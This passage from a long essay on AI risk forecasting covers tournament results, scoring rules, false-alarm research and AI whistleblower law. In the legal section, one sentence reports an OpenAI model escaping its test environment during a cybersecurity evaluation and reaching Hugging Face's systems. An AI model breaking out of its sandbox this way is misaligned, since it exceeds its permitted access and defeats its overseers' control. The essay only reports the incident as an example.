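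That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on the set-up. If both people answer the same questions, the logarithmic score needs only about 100,000 of them. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. An exaggerator who says 1% for events that really have a one-in-a-million chance is easier to catch, because if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in 300 independent questions. Organisers can write hundreds of questions about unlikely bank failures, accidents and storms. But they can't show that someone who is good at forecasting those events is also good at estimating the risk from AI, so the objection about similar cases still stands.

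Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration. Its penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, so they argue that a forecaster with a range of estimates does best to report the higher end, but her best report is the average. If she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, she should report 0.55%. This is more than five times her lower estimate, but it is also the right number to use in a decision. Their worry about who takes part is harder to answer. People who fear AI may be more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting, and outcomes will not soon show whether this has biased the estimates.

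The best reply to their conclusion about policy is that doing nothing also implies a probability, because by the cost-loss rule a government that rejects a precaution is acting as if the danger were below some threshold. If the United States values each of its 340 million people at $10 million, a testing rule that costs $10 billion and removes one-hundredth of the danger is worthwhile when the chance of extinction is above 0.03%. The tournament's median superforecaster put that chance at 0.38% and its median AI specialist at 3%, so both would support the rule. A halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion and removes half the danger has a threshold of about 0.6%, so the two groups would disagree about it.

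Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the share of the danger removed is also a guess. The same arithmetic would justify spending large sums to prevent an alien invasion if someone put its chance at one in a thousand. An estimate needs some evidence before anyone multiplies it by a huge loss. Defenders of the tournament say that its numbers still help locate disagreements, even if all of them are wrong.

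A regulator can accept much of this criticism and still use the estimates to check whether a measure is justified at every figure that informed people defend. If it is justified only at the highest figures, the regulator needs other grounds for it. For example, a testing rule might also prevent cyberattacks within a few years, and people can score forecasts of those attacks.

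## What forecasting tournaments about AI have shown

Long-range probabilities would be easier to trust if the forecasters had done well on shorter-range questions. Three projects now allow a partial check: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI Digest's 2025 survey, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has collected forecasts since June 2025. In all three, most forecasters underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. But those who expected more of AI have gained less credit than one might think, often because they overestimated something else.

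### Two groups that kept disagreeing

The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did not converge in their estimates of the risks, Astral Codex Ten reports. The organisers had hoped that the specialists' knowledge of subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate, combined with the superforecasters' skill with probabilities, would lead the 169 participants to agree on the size of each danger.

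According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the median AI specialist gave about a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, a gap of about eightfold instead of sixfold.

The same guide suggests that specialists reasoned from what is unusual about AI, while superforecasters reasoned from how seldom new technologies have caused catastrophes. If so, both groups could learn the same facts and still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute found an even wider gap in the later collaboration between 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

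### What 38 settled questions can show

Four of the 38 questions settled by mid-2025 were about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
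| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised by fast progress and sometimes by slow progress. If we read each figure as the chance of AI doing at least that well, the figures should average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand attempts, and 24.6% or less, as the specialists did, about once in 25. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. If they amount to a single question, a calibrated forecaster would give a figure as low as the superforecasters' average about one time in ten, and as low as the specialists' about one time in four. The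 strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two cases.

Specialists forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual total was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their better results on AI may come from real information or from an enthusiasm for their own subjects that happened to match the outcome once.

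Over all 38 questions, the two groups roughly tied. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because the test was short and many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to give weak evidence of beating the "no change" rule but not the trend rule.

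The groups may differ in skill even though they tied over 38 questions. In the 100-question example, the informed dissenter knew more than the consensus follower, but after 38 independent questions her lead on the Brier score would typically be one standard error. If the questions came in linked groups of ten, as in the earlier calculation, her lead would be about half a standard error. Some people in the tournament could therefore have had real foresight about AI that the scores didn't reveal.

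A single bold, correct forecast also has little effect on a participant's average. Suppose a participant had given AI a 40% chance of gold at the Olympiad. Her Brier score on that question would be 0.36, against 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%. Over 38 questions, that difference improves her average by only 0.016, and too much optimism on a question about hydrogen could cancel the gain. An overall average is reasonable if the organisers want all-round forecasters. If they want people who understand AI, they should publish a separate score for AI questions and ask enough of them to make that score informative.

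The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about long-run dangers. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, so this record supports neither the worried nor the unworried.

A weak correlation between skill and worry might still have gone unnoticed. With so few questions, lasting skill could plausibly account for only 30% of the variation in people's scores, and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 would then show up as about 0.16, roughly the smallest detectable in a sample of 169 people. The result does rule out the strong link that organisers would need to choose forecasters of extinction by their accuracy on short-run questions.

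The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, superforecasters will get 4.6 and specialists 2.4 if he says so, and 0.01 and 0.09 if he doesn't. The specialists will therefore do much better than the superforecasters if he says so and only slightly worse if he doesn't, but the result will depend on how one person uses the term.

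### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The people who answered AI Digest's survey at the start of 2025 were quite unlike the superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If pessimists about the future tended to exaggerate, this group's forecasts for 2025 should have been much too high.

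| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = skilled human) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
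| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. The RE-Bench result is less reliable because it comes from one Google model on five of the seven tasks, and rival models might have done better. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on the seven tasks. An entry form that rejects impossible answers can catch such mistakes.

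The biggest error was in forecasting revenue. Part of it came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included an old number for OpenAI, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. However, respondents, who were more confident about AI than almost anyone else, commonly expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

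Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem. A few expected more than 5%, because they thought lost jobs and fears about safety would suddenly attract attention. AI 2027's worst error was on the same measure. People who think about a danger all day may overestimate how soon others will notice it.

The survey also asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. Excluding a question that the organisers voided, the median forecasts were 60% for a higher rating in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. Most of the error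 comes from the weapons question. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise new threats, but OpenAI's definition also covered meaningful help for people with basic training, and models reached that level first.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly everyone in the survey expected such machines within fifteen years, so the comparison does not show how well sceptics forecast.

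Forecasters' scores also can't settle who is right about the long run, because people who disagree about it can make the same short-term forecasts. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world. Much of their disagreement is about whether AI's test scores measure progress towards that point, so they could make identical forecasts of next year's test scores. To distinguish their views, organisers would need to ask about things Erdil thinks will lag, such as how much work AI does in ordinary companies.

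### The expert panel's early misses

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts of the kind governments consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers also survey superforecasters and the public. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

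Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date within weeks. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still far too low, but because each problem is worth almost 7 points, the test gives only a rough measure of the error.

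The same thing happened the following spring, when the panel forecast the length of software task, in human expert time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the testing organisation METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The institute's separate study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters found that in early 2025 AI had crossed one important threshold that most of the experts hadn't expected it to reach until 2030.

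These early results exaggerate the pattern somewhat. A forecast that is too low is proven wrong on the day AI passes it, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Halfway through, the forecasts already proven wrong will therefore be mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters were well calibrated. Most of the panel's questions have deadlines at the end of 2027 or later, so it is too early to rank its members. Still, when a forecast for 2030 is proven wrong within weeks, that is hard to explain by this effect alone.

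The panel has noticed its mistakes and, as one would hope, raised its estimate of AI's impact. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, it twice rated how much AI would affect the world by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology as important as the credit card and 9 means one as important as agriculture. The average rating rose by 0.20 among experts who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06, and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower.

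Forecasts of the speed of AI progress matter for warnings because the panel thinks that speed affects the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This fivefold difference is nearly as large as the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, which used the same definition of catastrophe. So part of the disagreement about danger may be a disagreement about speed, and organisers can score forecasts of speed within a few years.

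### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematical problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. *Wave 2* (2025) reports the median expert's estimates as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

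AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within fifteen months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down even when the motion starts smoothly (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof together, and OpenAI checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

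It isn't yet clear that the 10% forecast did badly or that a 50% forecast would have done well, because the organisers haven't had to rule and their criteria leave room for doubt. The criteria require credible reports from the Clay Institute that either AI or humans who testify to substantial help from it found a solution. A panel of five mathematicians decides whether the help was substantial. If there are no credible reports, the answer is "no".

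The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also describes reaching the "required state of rigorous human understanding" as arduous and defends an unhurried evaluation. A generous referee could already take this as a report that AI has helped to find a solution. A strict one would wait for the institute to recognise the solution under its prize rules, which require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a delay of at least two years after publication. Under the strict reading, no solution announced in September 2026 or later can count by the end of 2027.

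Dan Mayland, a forecaster who also co-wrote the panel paper, anticipated this. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he read the prize rules, noticed the two-year delay and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the median expert's. The logarithmic scores for 2027 are below, where lower is better.

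| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Score if the ruling is "yes" | Score if the ruling is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Mayland) | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 10% (median expert) | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the ruling is "yes", the person who said 50% will beat the median expert by 1.61. The informed dissenter would need about 17 average questions to gain that much on the consensus follower. If the ruling is "no", the median expert will beat the person who said 50% by 0.59, and Mayland will score best of all, even though AI has done exactly what the question was meant to detect. Before the ruling, the 50% forecast has a better expected score than the median expert's only if the chance of a "yes" is above 27%.

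The low forecasts for 2027 are therefore poor evidence of what experts thought AI could do. Many respondents who gave low forecasts cited the two-year rule. Others gave reasons about AI itself, such as that current systems only match patterns and can't produce new concepts. A forecast of 10% might come from either.

The forecasts for 2040 are more informative, because a delay of a few years matters much less over fifteen. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of having done it by then. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and a tenth gave 10% or less, while another tenth gave 95% or more. If the Clay Institute recognises either proof by 2040, the experts who gave 10% or less will score 2.30 or higher and those who gave 95% or more will score 0.05 or lower, where lower is better. A minority was confidently right on this question, which the median does not show.

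The minority had some evidence from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Forecasters with high numbers often cited this, and Mayland called it the biggest influence on his own forecast. Those with low numbers mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis named the wrong company and was a few months too early, but he was much closer than the president. This is a reason to score company leaders' statements in the same way as everyone else's, though not to believe them in general, since they have obvious reasons to exaggerate.

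Other wordings of the question produced very different forecasts. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which counted solutions by anyone, 182 forecasters gave a median of 58%. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which required AI to work alone and a mathematics journal to publish the proof, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Someone who quoted only one of these forecasts could make forecasters in general look very accurate or very inaccurate.

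In 2026 another event nearly met the panel's criteria. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released.

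In both cases the organisers could have asked two questions. For the Millennium problems, they could have asked whether AI would produce a proof that passes a public proof checker, with named mathematicians confirming that the code states the right theorem, and whether the Clay Institute would recognise the solution. The two scores would then have separated foreseeing the breakthrough from having read the rules.

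### When the consensus is wrong

These errors matter most for schemes that use one group of forecasters to judge another. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave the Olympiad gold a 30% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Under a relative Brier score, she would have beaten them by 0.46 once the outcome was known. Under reciprocal scoring, which would have judged her by how closely she matched the superforecasters, she would have received a penalty of 0.077, and someone who copied them would have received none.

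Organisers have to rely on such judges for questions about 2100. Those questions depend partly on the speed of AI progress, about which forecasters have already made large errors. As a precaution, organisers can give the judges questions that settle within a year or two, then publish how often the outcomes surprised them and in which direction. If progress on several unrelated topics has been faster than a panel expected, a dissenter who expects fast progress shouldn't lose money for disagreeing with the panel.

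It would be a mistake to reward forecasters simply for expecting more than the consensus. Adding ten points to each of the survey's median forecasts for the four tests scored in percentages would have reduced the errors on the hacking and computer-use tests but increased those on FrontierMath and SWE-bench. The average error would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8. A forecast of greater public concern than the median would have been less accurate, as would a forecast of cheaper hydrogen than the 2022 tournament's.

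The forecasters who deserved a reward were those who knew where to depart from the consensus, for example by expecting more revenue and better AI hacking but less public alarm. Organisers can't identify them from the median, so they should publish the spread of forecasts and keep every individual record. The expert panel's organisers say they want to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like the programming test and see what they believe about other subjects. They should name those subjects before they know the winners, and score the same people again on questions that settle later. Otherwise they may pick people who are enthusiastic about every technology and were lucky that this one moved fast.

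## Handling false alarms and protecting people who warn

Governments, laboratories and newsrooms receive more warnings than they can act on, and in most cases the harm described in a good warning doesn't occur. How they respond to false alarms, and to the people who raise them, affects who will warn them next time.

### How much false alarms cost

In experiments described in his 1984 book on the "cry-wolf effect", the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time. In one version he gave three warnings over three minutes and let volunteers protect themselves at any point before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

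About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so their effects can be studied outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

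*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed about 800 people on what they had done after a recent tornado warning. The odds of protective action were about 2% lower for each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio. Yet most respondents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2, although the ratio was above 50% in most areas.

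Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States across four surveys and found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. The disagreement with Trainor and colleagues is too large to be due to chance. Trainor and colleagues' figure, taken at face value, means that the odds of protective action are 86% lower in a county where every warning is false than in one where none is. Lim and colleagues' two estimates for the same comparison are increases of 76% and 34%, and even the lower ends of the likely ranges are falls of only about 25% and 50%. One possible reason is that Trainor's team interviewed people within a month of a particular storm, while Lim's asked about tornadoes that people might barely remember. The false-alarm ratio also averaged 87% in the counties Lim's team studied, so few respondents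 lived where warnings were reliable.

False alarms can greatly weaken people's response when the alarms have nothing to do with the danger. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, the evacuation siren has gone off repeatedly by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. A resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting is a reasonable response to a faulty siren, but false tornado warnings usually follow real storms.

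Many people recognise this difference. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a threat that failed to develop as predicted, and 35% described a warning given without good reason. The US National Weather Service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false, or why. People who issue warnings about AI could do better by publishing a short note after each deadline that explains what evidence they had and what happened.

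Forecasters can also reduce false alarms by warning less often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters have raised their threshold for tornado warnings without becoming more skilful, so they now give fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

### Whether probabilities soften the effect

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared issuing fewer alarms with explaining them better. Its 354 participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised some of them when to salt, and the experimenters varied how likely freezing had to be before it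 advised salting. Half of the advised participants also saw the chance of freezing.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Share of its alarms that were false | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

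The costs are expected values given each participant's choices, and the best possible result was $920. Among participants who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night, which could have been chance. Showing them the probability saved $59, nearly half of what they were losing through poor decisions, and made them more likely to follow the advice. There was a moderate cry-wolf effect, with participants who received the most false alarms doing worst, but stating the probability helped more than avoiding false alarms.

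The experiment covered a narrow range, from 53% to 68% false alarms. Justified warnings about disasters with a 1% chance would be false alarms 99% of the time, and nobody knows whether people would tolerate that rate if they saw the numbers. The participants were also students playing for a few dollars.

Probabilities can discourage action when the danger is unlikely. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 17%. Between 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. Of 155 participants who saw probabilities, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who named a threshold for salting gave just under 30% on average. People may therefore take a 5% chance as a reason to relax. In these experiments, people did best when they saw both the probability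 and a recommendation.

Trust also depended on timing. Participants who saw inaccurate forecasts first rated their trust in later, accurate ones at 2.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 for those who saw the accurate ones first. A new warning scheme should therefore begin with questions it can forecast well, even if they are less interesting.

### When the warner and the listener have different thresholds

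Under the cost-loss rule, a researcher who would lose 100 times as much from a disaster as from a precaution should act when the probability of disaster is above 1%. If the official she warns would lose only ten times as much, his threshold is 10%. When the probability is between 1% and 10%, he is right to ignore an alarm that she is right to raise. After enough such alarms, he may conclude that she exaggerates and she that he is reckless, even if they agree about every probability.

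The software company from the first section shows the harm this can do. It has 100 releases, of which 20 have a 20% chance of a breach and 80 have a 1.25% chance. Protecting a release costs the company 1 unit and a breach costs it 10. Suppose a researcher who knows these probabilities counts a breach as a loss of 100, because she also cares about customers. If she can only say "protect this one", she will say it about all 100 releases, since even a 1.25% chance of losing 100 is worse than spending 1. The company expects five breaches, so it would lose 50 units by ignoring her and 100 by following her advice, and it does better to ignore her. If she gives the probabilities instead, the company protects only the 20 risky releases and expects to lose 30 units in total.

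She still has a case for protecting the other 80. Each has a 1.25% chance of a 100-unit loss, which averages 1.25 units, and protection costs 1. The company won't pay because customers bear nine-tenths of the loss. More warnings won't change that, but a subsidy or a liability law could. Publishing the probability separately shows that the two sides disagree about who should pay, not about how likely a breach is.

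In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development because, he said, China would not pause and if it pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His objection is about the consequences of a pause and leaves open how dangerous AI is. If he thinks that a pause would certainly let China pull ahead, and that this would be half as bad as an AI disaster, he should refuse a pause unless he puts the chance of disaster above 50%. A warning that the chance is 10% instead of 5% would not change his decision. A way of checking that China had also paused would be more likely to change it.

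A warning can state its probability separately from its recommendation: "We think the chance is 5%. We recommend acting because we think the loss would be about 100 times the cost of acting. Anyone who thinks it would be less than 20 times the cost should not act." The probability can be scored later, and listeners can replace the other numbers with their own.

Newsrooms face the same conflict. An editor who prints a false alarm loses readers' trust, but readers suffer most of the harm from a missed disaster. Kelsey Piper held back in print what she told her family about Covid-19. She could have published a probability and let her readers decide.

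### Blame after the event

Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a group of scientists met officials there in March 2009. The deputy head of Italy's civil protection department told a television interviewer that there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and the official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists and cut the official's sentence to two years, and the Supreme Court upheld both decisions in November 2015.

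Lerch and colleagues cite the trial as an example of judging forecasters only after a disaster, and describe the charge as a failure to warn. But the prosecutors mainly argued that experts had reassured residents, and that some who would normally have slept outdoors after a tremor had stayed inside as a result.

Seismologists seldom put the chance of a large earthquake above 1% a day, even during a run of tremors. Officials were therefore wrong to say there was no danger, and anyone who demanded that the whole city leave was wrong too. If officials had said that the chance was small but far higher than usual, people in weak old buildings could have slept elsewhere while people in strong ones stayed. A court can't judge from one earthquake whether 1% was a good estimate, but it can find that an official had no grounds for saying zero.

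Officials who are punished only for false reassurance learn to raise the alarm at every tremor. In 2011, Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers described a similar problem in American intelligence agencies, which they called "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies for missing signs of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. After each scandal, analysts had reason to make the opposite mistake.

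Suppose an analyst expects blame M for missing a disaster and blame F for a false alarm. To minimise blame, she should warn when the probability is above

F / (F + M).

After a missed attack, the penalty for failing to warn may be nine times the penalty for a false alarm, so a forecaster who minimizes her expected penalty warns whenever she puts the risk above 10%. After an embarrassing false alarm, that ratio may reverse, and she warns only above 90%. The same evidence for a 40% risk would therefore lead her to warn in the first case but not in the second.

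Organizations could score analysts on all their probabilities with a proper scoring rule, and separately judge how they reached them. Every few months, reviewers could draw a random sample of files and ask what probability the evidence supported. They should do this before anyone knows the outcomes, because people who know a disaster happened tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. If the reviewers say about 3% and the analyst said 2%, nobody should blame her if the disaster happens. If they say 20%, her estimate was a mistake even if no disaster happens.

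Under this approach, analysts have to write down hundreds of forecasts before their scores can separate skill from luck, and reviewers need time and access to secrets. Analysts who are judged on their methods may learn to document their work neatly instead of forecasting well, so the scores have to count too. Written probabilities can also become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives officials a reason to keep them vague. After 309 deaths, a forecaster's average Brier score is unlikely to satisfy the victims' relatives. Organisations should therefore set up the system before a disaster and publish enough of its results for outsiders to trust it afterwards.

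### What a sacrifice proves

When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the company backed down after press coverage.

Employees who risk a lot of money to give a warning are sending what economists call a costly signal, because someone who didn't believe the warning would be unlikely to take that risk. Suppose that one in 20 employees who fear a disaster would risk the money, but only one in 1,000 of those who don't. If the two groups are equally large, about 98% of the people who take the risk are from the worried group, so a listener can be fairly sure that their fear is sincere.

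The sacrifice is weak evidence of whether the fear is accurate, and the people who make it may even tend to be overconfident. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of disaster, and equal numbers of employees put the chance at 10% and at 70%. If 5% of the first group and 35% of the second resign, seven out of eight people who resign will be overconfident. To judge Kokotajlo's calibration, a listener has to look at his forecasts, such as those in AI 2027.

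Listeners should apply the same caution to people who stay. An employee with $2 million in company shares has a reason to be reassuring, so the silence of a thousand such employees is weak evidence that all is well. If listeners take critics seriously only after they resign, the company loses its best-informed critics, who then lose access to new evidence.

Employees can reduce the risk of speaking out by doing it together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In 2026, about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. But people who sign the same text may be copying one another, so their signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,337 independent opinions. Organisers would learn more by asking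 each signer privately for a probability.

A register of warnings could let insiders submit forecasts under a fixed pseudonym, with a trusted outsider checking where they work. They could then build a track record with less risk to their jobs. The main weakness is that a forecast about a test known to only five people may identify its author, so the register should delay publishing such forecasts until more people know about the test.

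### Legal protection in late 2026

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their company has broken the law. This leaves a gap for AI, because many of the dangers that worry insiders don't involve breaking the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and told the government, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them.

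| Law or bill | What a person may report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Breaches of the act, and dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Breaches of the act | Whistleblower protection since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, health or national security | In a Senate committee in June 2026 |

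Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, according to Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on older, weaker laws. The threshold of 50 casualties also excludes smaller incidents that would give the earliest evidence of a larger danger.

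The European law gives workers more help in proving retaliation. Once a worker shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm had another cause. Without this rule, retaliation is very hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the two were unrelated, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Protection covers only reports of breaches, but the EU act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may itself be a breach.

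Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, it would let employees warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the best chance of a vote. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, the draft could weaken California's protection before Congress replaces it.

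The bills wisely protect anyone with a reasonable belief, whether or not the harm happens. It would help if they also stated that a danger can be "substantial" at a low probability. A 2% chance of a disaster that would kill thousands is worth reporting, even though an employee who honestly estimates a 2% chance will usually see no disaster.

### Warnings between rival laboratories

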